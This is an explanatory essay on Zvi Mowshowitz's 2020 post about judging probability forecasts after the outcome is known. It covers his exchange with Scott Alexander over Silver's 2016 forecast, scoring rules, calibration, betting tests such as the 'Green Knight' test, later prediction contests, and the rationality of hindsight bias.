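# Zvi Mowshowitz on Judging Predictions in Hindsight

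## The post and the dispute that prompted it

"Evaluating Predictions in Hindsight" is an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former trader, on how to judge a forecast once the outcome is known. Mowshowitz posted it to the discussion forum LessWrong on 16 April 2020. It deals mostly with probability forecasts, which state the chance, such as 70%, that an event will happen. One well-known case behind it is the election forecaster Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 US presidential election. Just before the election, Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, and Trump's win raised the question of whether Silver had been wrong.

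Many people thought Silver's forecast was wrong, since 29% sounds like "probably not". But things with a 29% chance should happen a little more than one time in four, and a forecaster whose 29% events never happened would be making a different mistake. So the result alone can't show whether Silver's forecast was good or bad. Some forecasts between 0% and 100% must be bad, so "unlikely things sometimes happen" can't always be a sufficient defence.

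### Alexander's argument

On 14 April 2020, two days before Mowshowitz's essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used Silver's number in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, an essay about the press. Many news outlets had played down the coronavirus through February 2020, and people often complained afterwards that journalists and the experts they relied on had predicted badly. Alexander thought this complaint was too lenient, because prediction is very hard and even the best forecasters miss things.

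Alexander offered three forecasts as evidence. The first was Silver's 29%. The other two came from the superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified by their unusually accurate results in forecasting tournaments. Shortly before the 2016 referendum, they gave Britain a 23% chance of voting to leave the European Union. On 20 February 2020, they gave only a 3% chance that there would be 200,000 or more coronavirus cases a month later, and there were. He also noted that the stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. He did not mean this as criticism of Silver or Tetlock, who he thought were working "at close to optimum", about as well as anyone could with the information they had.

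Alexander reasoned that journalists couldn't be blamed for missing the pandemic if the best forecasters had missed it too, but he did blame them for how they responded to uncertainty. He had once surveyed a forum about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Frequent users, many of whom had paid for it, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a control group with no interest in signing up gave it 15%. The groups gave similar odds but disagreed about how much a small chance of a very large benefit was worth. Alexander wanted journalists to treat the virus in the same way, with a 10% chance of a pandemic that wrecks the world economy being a headline and a reason to prepare long before anyone has proof.

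Alexander's model was the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and then urged readers to stock up on food and supplies. Alexander said that the first part was wrong as a prediction, but that the advice was right. He even said that exact predictions become "almost superfluous" for someone good enough at handling uncertainty.

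Mowshowitz did not take up this part of the argument. By his own account, he was "instinctively" bothered by the use of the Trump and Brexit forecasts to show that prediction is hard, and even more bothered to see the coronavirus described in the same way. Citing 29% as an example of the difficulty of prediction treats it as a miss, if an excusable one, but Mowshowitz thought it was a good forecast. He said much less about the coronavirus, and the essay never really sets out what the better forecast would have been.

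A reader, Mitch Lindgren, had already raised a similar objection in the comments under *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. Lindgren wrote that Alexander's wording implied Silver and Tetlock were wrong, and asked what their numbers should have been, since surely the answer wasn't 100%. Alexander agreed that even an optimal forecaster will sometimes give less than a 50% chance to things that turn out to be true. He said much the same to Mowshowitz two days later. He thought they differed over a word, because he would call such a forecast "intelligently-made but wrong" and Mowshowitz would call it right.

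Mowshowitz answered that the word "wrong" matters. If 75% was the best estimate anyone could have made and the event didn't happen, he argued, calling the forecaster wrong is inaccurate. He argued that it is also harmful, because most people hear "wrong" as a judgment of the person. A long record might correct that judgment, but most people who make predictions never get one, and most audiences would ignore it anyway. Meanwhile, a pundit who was certain Trump would win is considered "right".

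This seems to me the stronger position, though it needs a distinction that ordinary speech tends to blur.

*What is a "Good" Prediction?*, a reply to Mowshowitz's essay, gives the example of someone who correctly predicts with great confidence that the sun will rise. The reply counts this as a good prediction in an instrumental sense, since anyone who relied on it did well. Whether it was good in an epistemic sense depends on what the forecaster had reason to believe, which the sunrise does not settle. If the sun had been very unlikely to rise, the confidence would have been a mistake even though the prediction came true.

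Before he wrote the essay, Mowshowitz had placed bets and priced prediction markets for a living, and had later worked as a trader. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. He wrote that he was ahead of the general public on the coronavirus, but that he failed to make much money from it, failed to warn people and left New York City far too late, in large part because he had predicted badly by his own standards. A forecasting newsletter of that month, *Whatever happened to forecasting?* (2020), called the essay a fun read and asked for a list of Mowshowitz's own predictions to grade.

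### Three ways to score a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Each January, Alexander published a list of predictions with probabilities, and after the year ended he checked his calibration. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) carried his results for 2019 a week before the dispute began. He asked readers not to complain that his 50% predictions meant nothing, because he already knew. They mean nothing because "50% that it rains" and "50% that it stays dry" are the same forecast, so the forecaster's wording determines which outcome counts as a hit.

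Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts. A single forecast of 70% can't be well or badly calibrated, because the event either happens or it doesn't, so its frequency can only be 100% or 0%.

The Brier score and the log score each give a number to a single forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many questions, it is the average of these squares, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

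The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. A 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens. If it does not, the score is ln 0.3 = −1.20, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 30% chance. Mowshowitz discusses this score, which he calls log likelihood. He does not mention the Brier score, which is common in forecasting tournaments.

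Here are Alexander's three figures under both rules, with a forecast of 50% for comparison.

| Forecast | What then happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Trump won | 0.50 | −1.24 |
| 23% | Britain voted to leave | 0.59 | −1.47 |
| 3% | Coronavirus cases passed 200,000 | 0.94 | −3.51 |
| 50% | Any of these | 0.25 | −0.69 |

All three forecasts did worse than a coin flip. This is very little evidence about the forecasters, because Alexander picked these cases for their surprising results, and anyone's record looks bad if you keep only the surprises. A pundit who had given Trump a 98% chance would have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 for the election, regardless of how good their reasoning was.

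The table also gives a reason to treat the coronavirus separately from the two votes. A rival who gave every event a 50% chance would have given Trump's victory 1.7 times the probability that Silver did, and the Brexit result 2.2 times its forecast probability. Those ratios are weak grounds for preferring the rival, but for the coronavirus the ratio is almost 17. One event can't prove that 3% was a bad forecast, but it is much stronger evidence against 3% than the election was against 29%. Saying that "prediction is hard" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

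### Easy mode and hard mode

Mowshowitz divides the problem in two. In what he calls easy mode, a forecaster has made many independent predictions, which can be compared with market prices or other sensible probabilities. Mowshowitz spent most of his working life in easy mode. Hard mode is everything else, often a single prediction about something that will happen only once.

The comparison matters because questions differ so much in difficulty. An average Brier score of 0.15 might be excellent on one list of questions and poor on another. *2020 predictions*, written soon after the essay, argues that calibration is the only real option without a baseline, but that a second person's forecasts on the same questions are enough to make Brier and log scores usable. Such a comparison also makes 50% forecasts useful. If one person says 50%, another says 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores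 are 0.25 and 0.04. Rewording the question would not change either score. Alexander later made such a comparison in *Mantic Monday*, scoring his April 2020 coronavirus predictions against those of Mowshowitz and another LessWrong user, Bucky. The conditions were not quite equal, as Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's answers first and Bucky had not.

Silver's forecast falls between the two modes. One reader of *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* tried to judge it as part of a series, citing from memory that Silver had given Barack Obama about 95% in 2008 and 90% in 2012. Multiplied by roughly 30% for Trump in 2016, these figures give the actual run of three winners a probability of about 26%. A forecaster who gave Trump 1% could have given the same run at most 1%, whatever they gave Obama. Ranking forecasters by this product is equivalent to ranking them by total log score, since adding logarithms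 corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only three elections, and 2016 accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two forecasters.

Mowshowitz holds that no single measure is best, even in easy mode. Several have merit, but each can mislead, and a forecaster who knows which one the judge will use can often find a way to look good on it. He treats calibration as a minimum. People who are badly calibrated can learn from that and correct it, and people who do not try to be calibrated are probably not trying to give accurate probabilities at all. He calls calibration "a good sanity check" but says it cannot replace a real evaluation.

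Mowshowitz complains that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell nobody anything useful, for instance by choosing questions with obvious answers. He makes this point only to show the limits of a good calibration result. He does not propose a separate scale for usefulness or offer a formula for measuring it.

In hard mode the measures no longer work, so a judge has to examine the reasoning: what the forecaster knew, what they could have found out, and whether the probability made sense given both. Mowshowitz found that his opinion of a prediction often depended "almost not at all on the outcome". He treats the outcome as one more piece of evidence about whether the reasoning was sound. This is how he resolves the difficulty with Silver, since a judge can have grounds for calling a one-off event's probability bad even though the event could never contradict it.

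Alexander accepted most of this but said that his own needs were different. His estimate of Joe Biden's chance of winning the Democratic nomination reflected how likely a win felt, not an explicit model he could test on past elections. The predictions he valued most were about questions with no market, such as whether he would be happier if he quit his job. He argued that calibration is one of the few checks that work there, and Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts are worth more where no market exists. But calibration only measures how far Alexander can trust his hunches as a group, so judging the one about his job requires examining his reasons for it.

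## Tests for many predictions: money, bets, log scores and calibration

The simplest test in easy mode is whether the forecaster made money betting on their predictions. For Mowshowitz, a prediction without a bet doesn't count. He trusts this test most when the record covers a long period and many separate bets of similar size and odds, with no chance of a ruinous loss, but few trading records meet those conditions.

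Profits are an especially unreliable test of predictions when large payoffs are rare. Suppose a trader repeatedly sells contracts for 3 cents each that pay the buyer $1 if an unlikely event happens, and the true chance is 5% each time. The trader loses an average of 2 cents per contract. But after 20 independent sales, there is still a 36% chance that none of the events has happened, in which case the trader would seem to have been right every time.

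If someone bets $100 on most questions and $10,000 on two, their overall result depends mostly on those two, and they may have bet more on them only because somebody was willing to take the other side. Profit also depends on skills other than forecasting, such as speed, negotiation and noticing mistyped prices. Mowshowitz thinks a strategy of trading more or less at random most of the time could still make a lot of money from other people's occasional blunders.

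His own results for 2023 are a fairly good record of this kind. In *2024 ACX Predictions*, he reports his results on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for the 2023 question list from Alexander's blog. He came out ahead in 30 markets and behind in 12, with an average gain or loss of 185 units, so he made about 3,300 in total. He paid an average initial price of about 58% and was right 71% of the time.

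If 58% had been the true chance in every market, and the markets had been independent, a record at least this good would occur about 5% of the time. That is decent evidence of skill, but the markets probably weren't independent. Mowshowitz says he may have benefited from a year when little happened outside AI, which would have helped every bet on the status quo. The results also include trades he made later in the year as prices moved, which he calls an unfair advantage, so they partly measure how well he traded on new information as well as how good his January forecasts were.

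### Simulated betting

A forecaster who never bets can still be given a version of this test if someone else fixes rules for betting on the published probabilities at market prices and works out what the bets would have earned. Mowshowitz's friend Seth Burn does this with sports models, including Silver's. Mowshowitz wants someone other than the forecaster to run the simulation in real time, since it is easy to find rules that would have made money last year. He also checks the biggest apparent opportunities by hand, because a wrongly recorded price would produce a large simulated profit that nobody could have made.

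Mowshowitz argues that even an honest simulation rewards "predictions that tend to disagree in the correct direction" rather than accuracy. Suppose the market gives an event a 50% chance and its true chance is 57%. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 90% will both buy at 50 cents and earn 7 cents a share on average, although 90% is much further from the true chance than the market's price was.

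Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, proved more generally that a trader can make steady profits with a model that is less accurate than the market, as long as the model's errors are sufficiently unrelated to the market's. The advantage comes from being able to choose a side. A bookmaker has to quote a price on everything and can lose money if a price is too high or too low, while a bettor only needs to be on the right side of it.

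How much this matters depends on the rule for bet size. Burn uses the Kelly criterion, which sets the share of a bankroll to bet so that the bankroll grows as fast as possible in the long run if the forecaster's probabilities are right. In the example, the 60% forecaster bets 20% of the bankroll and the 90% forecaster bets 80%. Beuoy (2026) explains in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* that each Kelly bet multiplies the bankroll by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. If the event doesn't happen, the 60% forecaster keeps 0.4/0.5, or 80%, of the money, and the 90% forecaster keeps only 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

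The logarithm of that ratio is the forecaster's log score minus the market's, so a simulation with full Kelly bets does measure accuracy. Over many bets like this one, the 60% forecaster's bankroll would typically grow by about 0.8% per bet, while the 90% forecaster's would shrink by about 30% per bet.

Mowshowitz thinks full Kelly is too harsh on a model that makes no adjustment for market prices. He prefers to bet one unit when the edge looks good enough, rising gradually to two or three units for larger edges. This is sensible with real money, but as a test it would again pass the 90% forecaster, who would even earn more than the 60% forecaster by imagining a larger edge and so betting more.

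Betting can also reveal differences that an average score misses. In an example from Beuoy, Bob and Alice give the home team's chance of winning a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob says 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, Alice says 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%, and the home team wins. Their average Brier scores are both 0.145. But if each starts with $50 and they make Kelly bets against each other throughout the game, Bob loses $9.45 to Alice, because he twice moves to a probability she has already given.

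The result of a betting test can depend heavily on which contracts the judge picks. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) judged models of the 2024 US elections by the profits of a simulated trader who believed them. No model beat the market on the headline contract, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar test, in which a trader who believed the model from Silver, FiveThirtyEight or *The Economist* lost 92 to 100 cents per dollar staked on the national presidential race. A trader who believed FiveThirtyEight's model on individual House districts earned 58 cents per dollar against the prices on Kalshi, a US exchange.

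The presidential figure comes from one election, so it is less damning than it looks. A trader who bets against the winner because the price seems slightly too high loses nearly the whole stake, just like one who thinks the winner has no chance. The House districts offer many separate results, though a national swing can move many of them together.

### The Green Knight test

In one of Mowshowitz's tests, the forecaster bets at the market's price and must then let the market bet the same amount at the forecaster's price. The test is modelled on the Arthurian legend in which a knight swings at the Green Knight and must then let the Green Knight swing back.

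A forecaster whose probability *q* is above the market's price *m* thinks the contract is cheap and buys one share at *m*. Other traders think *q* is too expensive, so they sell the forecaster another share at *q*. Each share pays *X*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the two shares together earn 2*X* − *m* − *q*. With the market at 50%, someone who says 60% pays an average of 55 cents a share, and someone who says 90% pays 70 cents.

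Multiplying the total by the size of the disagreement gives

(*q* − *m*)(2*X* − *m* − *q*) = (*m* − *X*)² − (*q* − *X*)².

The right-hand side is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. If *q* is below *m*, the forecaster sells at both prices and the same formula holds. So a forecaster who trades shares in proportion to the size of the disagreement makes money on the Green Knight test whenever their Brier score is better than the market's. Mowshowitz doesn't draw this connection, but it lets anyone with a list of forecasts and market prices run this form of the test without simulating trades.

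The table returns to the market at 50% and a true chance of 57%, and gives average results for different forecasts.

| Forecast | Profit at the market's price, one share | Profit at both prices, one share each | Brier improvement on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| 57% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0049 |
| 60% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.0040 |
| 64% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 90% | 0.07 | −0.26 | −0.1040 |

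Forecasts of 60% and 90% make the same money betting at the market's price, but only the 60% forecast passes. The cutoff is 64%, which is as far above the true chance as the market's price is below it.

The third column shows a weakness of trading one share per question, however much the forecaster disagrees with the market. Someone who knows the true chance is 57% does best by saying 51%, just enough to be on the right side of the market. If the bets scale with the disagreement, the forecaster does best by saying 57%. Mowshowitz says the two bets on a question should be the same size, but he doesn't say how the size should vary from question to question.

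He also describes a harder version in which the forecaster only takes bets at their own prices. If the true probability is 57%, a forecaster who says 60% loses an average of 3 cents a share, and one who says 57% only breaks even. This is presumably why he asks only that the forecaster not lose substantially.

Mowshowitz expects almost everyone to fail the Green Knight test unless they give market prices a lot of weight, and says the aim is to "fail it less". He recalls passing it convincingly once, outside the pricing of derivatives. For 2024 he began writing down "blind" forecasts before he looked at prediction markets. He gave an 85% chance that Artemis II, NASA's planned crewed flight around the Moon, would launch that year. He had looked at how often past missions were delayed, but those delays came much later in the preparations. He then found Manifold at 17%, and entered 22% in the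 contest. The mission did not fly in 2024. Buying a share at the market's price would have lost 17 cents, and honouring his blind price would have lost another 85.

### How much one question can change a log score

Mowshowitz likes the log score because it gives what he calls perfect incentives, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But he finds the total hard to interpret. He says one extra unlikely event, or one certainty in place of a coin flip, can cancel the gains from a better model, sometimes over thousands of questions.

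A commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that people rarely go beyond 99%, so they rarely lose more than about 4.6 points on one question, while a 50% prediction loses 0.69 whatever happens. The commenter argued that both losses are small when spread over thousands of questions.

They are both right, for different sizes of improvement. If the true chance is 50% on every question, a forecaster who always says 52% loses an average of about 0.0008 per question compared with one who says 50%, and a forecaster who says 60% loses about 0.02. Replacing one coin flip with a certainty that everyone gets right changes the total by 0.69, as much as correcting the 2-point error on about 870 questions or the 10-point error on 34. A single miss at 99% lowers the total by as much as the smaller error does over about 5,750 questions, or the larger one over 226. "Thousands" is therefore fair for fine improvements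 to an already good model, but far too many for bad mistakes. Mowshowitz himself accepts the point about bad mistakes. He says that someone who gives 99% to things with a 75% chance will show up clearly, and this error loses about 0.60 per question.

The certainty stops being a problem if both forecasters answer the same questions, because it changes both totals equally. Mowshowitz really trusts log scores only for this kind of comparison. Using the same questions doesn't remove luck, though. The 52% forecaster will beat the 50% forecaster on every question where the event happens, which is half of them. It would take around 10,000 independent questions for the average gap between them to reach twice its standard error, the usual size of chance variation in an average. For the 10-point error, it would take about 400. Most people who publish a yearly list of predictions will never make close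 to 400.

### Calibration

A calibration test needs only the forecasts and the results. Alexander first reverses any forecast below 50%, so that a 10% chance of an event becomes a 90% chance that it won't happen, and then counts how many forecasts came true at each level. In *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, he reports that his 60% predictions came true 11 times out of 22, his 70% predictions 20 times out of 26 and his 80% predictions 20 times out of 23. He saw no consistent pattern of errors. The result for the 60% group is only about one standard error below the expected rate.

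Apart from choosing easy questions, forecasters can cheat on the calibration test by mixing different kinds of question. A forecaster could give a 75% chance to each of 100 statements, of which 50 are certainly true and 50 are about coin flips. On average 75 will come true, which is perfect calibration, and the expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875. Someone who gives the certainties 100% and the coin flips 50% is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better expected score of 0.125 because they distinguish the certain statements from the coin flips.

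This can also happen without any intent to cheat. For 2019, Alexander gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic field at the end of the year. One of the four did, so the calibration looks fine. Mowshowitz thought the forecasts were sloppy because the four clearly weren't equally likely to lead.

Alexander defended calibration by saying that it still works where no market exists, such as for his personal decisions. He added that most people aren't trying to beat the market, and that accepting its price is good enough for nearly everyone except investors, gamblers and experts in the subject. This is a good defence of calibration as a private check. Someone testing their own hunches has no reason to hide coin flips among certainties, and would find it useful to learn that their 60% hunches come true half the time. The defence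 is weaker when a stranger reads the record, because the stranger can't see how the questions were chosen.

In *2020 predictions*, Bucky suggests a small improvement to the usual round-number probabilities, using levels such as 65%, 75%, 85%, 91% and 95%, which are more evenly spaced in odds. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, but going from 80% to 90% multiplies them by 2.25, so the round numbers are too far apart near the ends. Bucky had often wanted an answer between two of the high options.

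### The contests of 2020 and 2021

In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander scored a contest between himself, Mowshowitz and Bucky on 20 coronavirus questions. He used a log score adjusted so that a prediction of 50% always earned zero, which made the best possible total about 14. Mowshowitz came first, Alexander second and Bucky third. Alexander and Bucky both finished below zero, so they would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

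A few confident mistakes accounted for most of the points lost. Under this rule, a correct 90% forecast scores 0.59 and a wrong one scores -1.61, so one wrong forecast cancels nearly three correct ones. All three forecasters gave about a 90% chance that the San Francisco Bay Area's lockdown would end before the November election, and at least 80% that bettors on PredictIt would be sure of the presidential winner within a day. Alexander judged both predictions wrong.

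Mowshowitz's total was also negative until a late rule change made it barely positive. The change seems to have been the ruling on whether people widely considered New York the worst-hit US city. Alexander had meant to answer no, but Mowshowitz ran a poll and got the answer changed to yes. He had been willing to bet on yes up to 95%, so the new answer raised his total by 2.9 points.

His numbers were betting limits, which aren't quite forecasts. He had treated Alexander's probabilities as market prices and said how far he would move them by betting, an exercise he calls buy/sell/hold. If he would buy up to 80%, his own estimate might be 80% or well above it. He later said that these limits had helped his score, because his real opinions about the pandemic were more overconfident than his bets.

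Bucky later scored the questions on other subjects from the same list and came first with 2.07, ahead of Mowshowitz on 1.80 and Alexander on 1.53. This result also depended on a ruling, Bucky's decision that Britain and the European Union did not extend their "transition" trade deal. Alexander had decided that they did, but Bucky seems to have been right. Bucky had given an extension 30% and the other two had given it 80%. Under Alexander's ruling, Bucky would have come last, with totals of roughly 1.2 for Bucky, 3.2 for Mowshowitz and 2.9 for Alexander.

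LessWrong user Simon M compared Alexander's and Mowshowitz's predictions for 2021 with those of prediction markets and the forecasting site Metaculus on 19 questions. The average Brier scores were 0.20 for Alexander, 0.16 for Mowshowitz and 0.14 for the markets. Alexander thought the comparison was slightly biased against him, because Mowshowitz had seen his answers and could choose which to change.

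Mowshowitz objected that he hadn't looked up market prices for many of the questions, and that he had again given betting limits, which Simon M had to turn into probabilities. For example, on whether experts would come to recognise vitamin D as a Covid treatment, he had bet against it only up to 75%, but said his true estimate was 80%. He also said that Simon M had recorded his forecast on one question as 50% when he meant 20%. Correcting that error alone would change his average by 0.011, about half the gap between him and the markets. Simon M had apparently used an outdated copy of the post. He also apologised for not asking whether Mowshowitz was happy to have his comments compared with market forecasts.

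Mowshowitz also found it strange to lose points where he had noticed that two of Alexander's prices were inconsistent and recommended a profitable pair of bets. Simon M replied that Alexander wasn't offering to trade at those prices. This seems fair, since you can profit from an inconsistency in someone else's forecasts without having a better forecast than the market.

With only 19 questions, single answers matter a lot. The total gap between Alexander and Mowshowitz is about 0.8. One question about the Dow Jones stock index moved it by 0.24 in Alexander's favour, and another moved it by 0.45 in Mowshowitz's.

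The choice of questions also mattered. In *evaluating 2021 acx predictions*, Mowshowitz gave himself an "overall lousy grade" for the year even though he beat Alexander, because the comparison left out his worst group of Covid forecasts. Those forecasts mostly failed together when the Delta and Omicron variants arrived. In one, he gave a 70% chance that the US would average fewer than 10,000 official cases a day in December, while Alexander gave 30%. Adding that question alone would have halved Mowshowitz's total lead over Alexander.

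## Judging a single prediction after the outcome is known

Friedman notes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that the standard way to tell poor judgment from bad luck is to score many judgments together. That isn't possible in hard mode, where there is only one prediction to judge, so Mowshowitz looks for probabilities that are obviously wrong. He also asks how often the event would turn out the same way if it were repeated, what people know now that they didn't know then, whether the forecaster's conditional probabilities and updates make sense, and which hidden assumptions failed.

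### Obviously wrong probabilities

Some numbers look wrong immediately to anyone who knows the subject, while others look wrong only on reflection or because they conflict with the forecaster's other numbers. Mowshowitz treats the size of the mistakes a critic can find, and how hard they are to spot, as a measure of forecast quality. An apparent mistake may mean that the forecaster is bluffing or has missed an important fact, or it may just be a data-entry error in a statistical model. Sometimes the forecaster is right and the critic learns something.

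Alexander's Bitcoin forecasts for 2019 take some reflection to judge. Bitcoin cost about $3,500 at the time, and he gave it a 90% chance of ending the year above $1,000, 50% above $3,000 and 20% above $5,000. That leaves 30% for a price between $3,000 and $5,000, the same as for prices above $5,000 and below $1,000 combined. Mowshowitz thought this range was far too narrow for such a volatile asset, and says he thought so at the time. His objection rests on Bitcoin's earlier swings, so it would be just as good if the price had not roughly doubled.

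Alexander also gave Donald Trump a 90% chance of still being President at the end of 2019, but only a 70% chance of leading the prediction markets for the Republican nomination. These numbers imply at least a 20% chance that Trump would be President but not leading, and a 10% chance that he would have left office for any reason, including death or illness. Alexander therefore rated the first outcome at least twice as likely as the second, even though Trump was in his seventies and had no credible opponent for the nomination.

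The subtraction doesn't show which probability to change. Mowshowitz would have changed both, to 80% or 85% for staying in office and at least 80% for the nomination. With 85% and 80%, the smallest possible chance of being President without leading falls to 5%. Trump did stay in office, so lowering the probability of that would have moved it further from the outcome.

Alexander replied that the nomination had looked less safe in late 2018, when Trump was handling a government shutdown badly and even Republicans were starting to complain. He conceded that 70% might have been silly even then. Anyone could have calculated the 20% on the day he published his list, but deciding that it was too high takes political judgment, which is harder to separate from knowing the result.

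### Rewinding the 2016 election

To judge how predictable an event was, Mowshowitz imagines rewinding time and asks how often it would turn out the same way. In sport, he asks what the odds would be if the same teams played again next week. He also separates conditions the forecaster could have checked from those nobody could have known. A result may have been certain to someone who knew everything but unpredictable from the available information.

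In the 2016 presidential election, Trump lost the popular vote and barely won the electoral college, after many things went his way in the final week. Mowshowitz thinks a Clinton win would have been no more surprising than Trump's, even in hindsight.

But simply replaying such a close election from the morning of the vote might give Trump a chance near 50%, rather than Silver's 29%. Mowshowitz says that Trump could not reasonably have been the favourite, and his range of about 20% to 40% also depends on what people knew beforehand. The polls had Clinton ahead, but past elections showed that a lead of that size wasn't safe.

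The other questions mostly support the same range. One commenter thought the only good reason to predict a Trump win was having worked out that the polls overstated Clinton's support among white voters without degrees. Very few people had done that. Silver had also given Trump about a 10% chance of winning while losing the popular vote, which is what happened. That scenario made up about a third of Trump's chances in his forecast. Pundits who put Trump's chances near zero were assuming Clinton's lead was safe.

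Mowshowitz therefore calls Silver's forecast "actually a pretty great prediction". In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that the best political experts gave Clinton about a 70% chance and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Both groups favoured Clinton, who lost, but only the 70% forecasts fall within Mowshowitz's range.

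Mowshowitz thinks certainty that Trump would win was an even worse error than certainty that Clinton would. His example is the cartoonist Scott Adams, who gave Trump a 98% chance of winning in May 2016. If the right forecast for Trump was 30%, saying 0% adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected Brier score, and saying 100% adds 0.7² = 0.49. Even if the right forecast was 40%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. Mowshowitz says betting on Trump at market prices was a great trade, but calling his win inevitable was wrong.

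He makes an exception for cases where the winner had something in reserve and never needed to use it, because a close win can then have been almost certain. He thinks this would apply to Trump only if the election was stolen, or would have been stolen if Trump had been about to lose, and he saw no evidence of either.

Mowshowitz thinks the Brexit vote "follows a very similar pattern", but the same commenter disagreed, saying that the polls were essentially tied, so nothing could justify giving Leave less than 40%. If so, the superforecasters' 23% was a bad forecast by the same reasoning that defends Silver's forecast. Mowshowitz believed the polls had shown Remain ahead. Checking the old polls could settle this disagreement, but knowing the result of the vote can't.

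### Updates and hidden assumptions

Mowshowitz also asks how a forecaster would have changed a probability as events unfolded. The possible changes, weighted by how likely each one is, should average about zero. If they don't, the forecaster should have changed the probability already.

In the comments under his essay, he applied a version of this check to Joe Biden's price in the prediction markets. The price was about 15% before Biden entered the race for the 2020 nomination, and it more than doubled when he entered. If Biden was 70% likely to run, and his price would be 30% if he entered and zero if he stayed out, the earlier price should have been 0.7 × 30% = 21%.

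A price of 15% doesn't fit those numbers. To average 15%, Biden's price would have had to fall to −20% if he stayed out. Even if it fell to zero, 15% makes sense only if he was at most 50% likely to run.

Alexander's prediction looks good by this measure. He had given Biden 20%, above the market, and made money betting on him in January 2019. Mowshowitz still called 20% "way too low" in hindsight, but the calculation doesn't show that unless Biden's chances were much higher than 30% after he entered the race. A price can also rise later because of news nobody could have expected, so one jump only suggests that the earlier estimate was too low.

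Another of Alexander's pairs gave Theresa May a 70% chance of still being British prime minister at the end of 2019, and Britain a 60% chance of having left the European Union. For both to be right, May staying in office without Brexit had to be 10 percentage points more likely than Brexit happening and May leaving office. Mowshowitz thought Brexit without May was at least as likely as May without Brexit. Alexander explained that May had recently survived a no-confidence vote, that her opponents couldn't force another until December, and that she had often failed without resigning. Mowshowitz conceded the point, but doubted that anyone could have convinced him at the time.

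Mowshowitz found a similar conflict in his own forecasts for 2021. He had given a 70% chance of low US Covid numbers in December and a 60% chance that a variant nobody yet knew about would make up more than a quarter of cases. Together, these forecasts imply at least a 30% chance that a major new variant would spread and cases would still be very low. In his review, he asked why he had made his other Covid predictions if he had known to expect a variant. By then, he thought the 70% should have been 40% to 50%.

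New information had made another of Mowshowitz's forecasts worse. He first gave a 30% chance that Google would widely allow remote work, "no questions asked". He cut this to 10% after learning that Google had said it would not. Alexander judged that Google did allow it. In hindsight, Mowshowitz preferred his first number and criticised himself for trusting the company's announcement so much in such uncertain conditions.

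### How much the outcome should count

All these verdicts come from people who already know what happened. Alexander agreed with most of the criticisms of his 2019 forecasts, but he couldn't tell whether Mowshowitz had shown him his errors or they agreed because they both now knew the results. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the criticisms are right. Mowshowitz admitted he couldn't be sure he was "playing fair". He suggested writing down the basic reasoning with each prediction, which would also let forecasters mark themselves wrong when they got the right answer for the wrong reasons.

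Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that this shift is often rational. One reason is that a judge rarely has all the evidence the forecaster had. A railway employee knows things about a dangerous stretch of track that a juror can't learn from a summary. If a train derails there, the juror has some reason to think the employee's evidence pointed to a derailment.

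Mowshowitz reasoned similarly about three of Alexander's predictions for his own reader survey. Alexander gave them probabilities of 40%, 60% and 60%, and all three came true. If they were independent, the chance of that was about 14%. Mowshowitz wondered whether Alexander had good reasons for these hunches but was too modest to give them higher probabilities.

Hedden's other reason applies even when the judge has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. In one of his examples, someone has data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If the exposed person gets cancer, the first version is much more likely to be correct.

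The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how far a verdict should move. Suppose a judge thinks it equally plausible that the evidence before the 2016 election supported a 20% or a 40% chance for Trump, for an average of 30%. A Trump win is twice as likely if 40% was right, so the judge should now give 40% two-thirds of the weight, which raises the average to 33%. A judge who found 5% and 55% equally plausible would also start at 30%, but should move to 51%. In general, when the event happens, the average rises by the variance of the possible figures divided by their mean. The result should therefore matter little to someone who already has a good idea of what the evidence supported.

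Hedden doesn't claim that hindsight shifts are always rational. People may move too far, or move for reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

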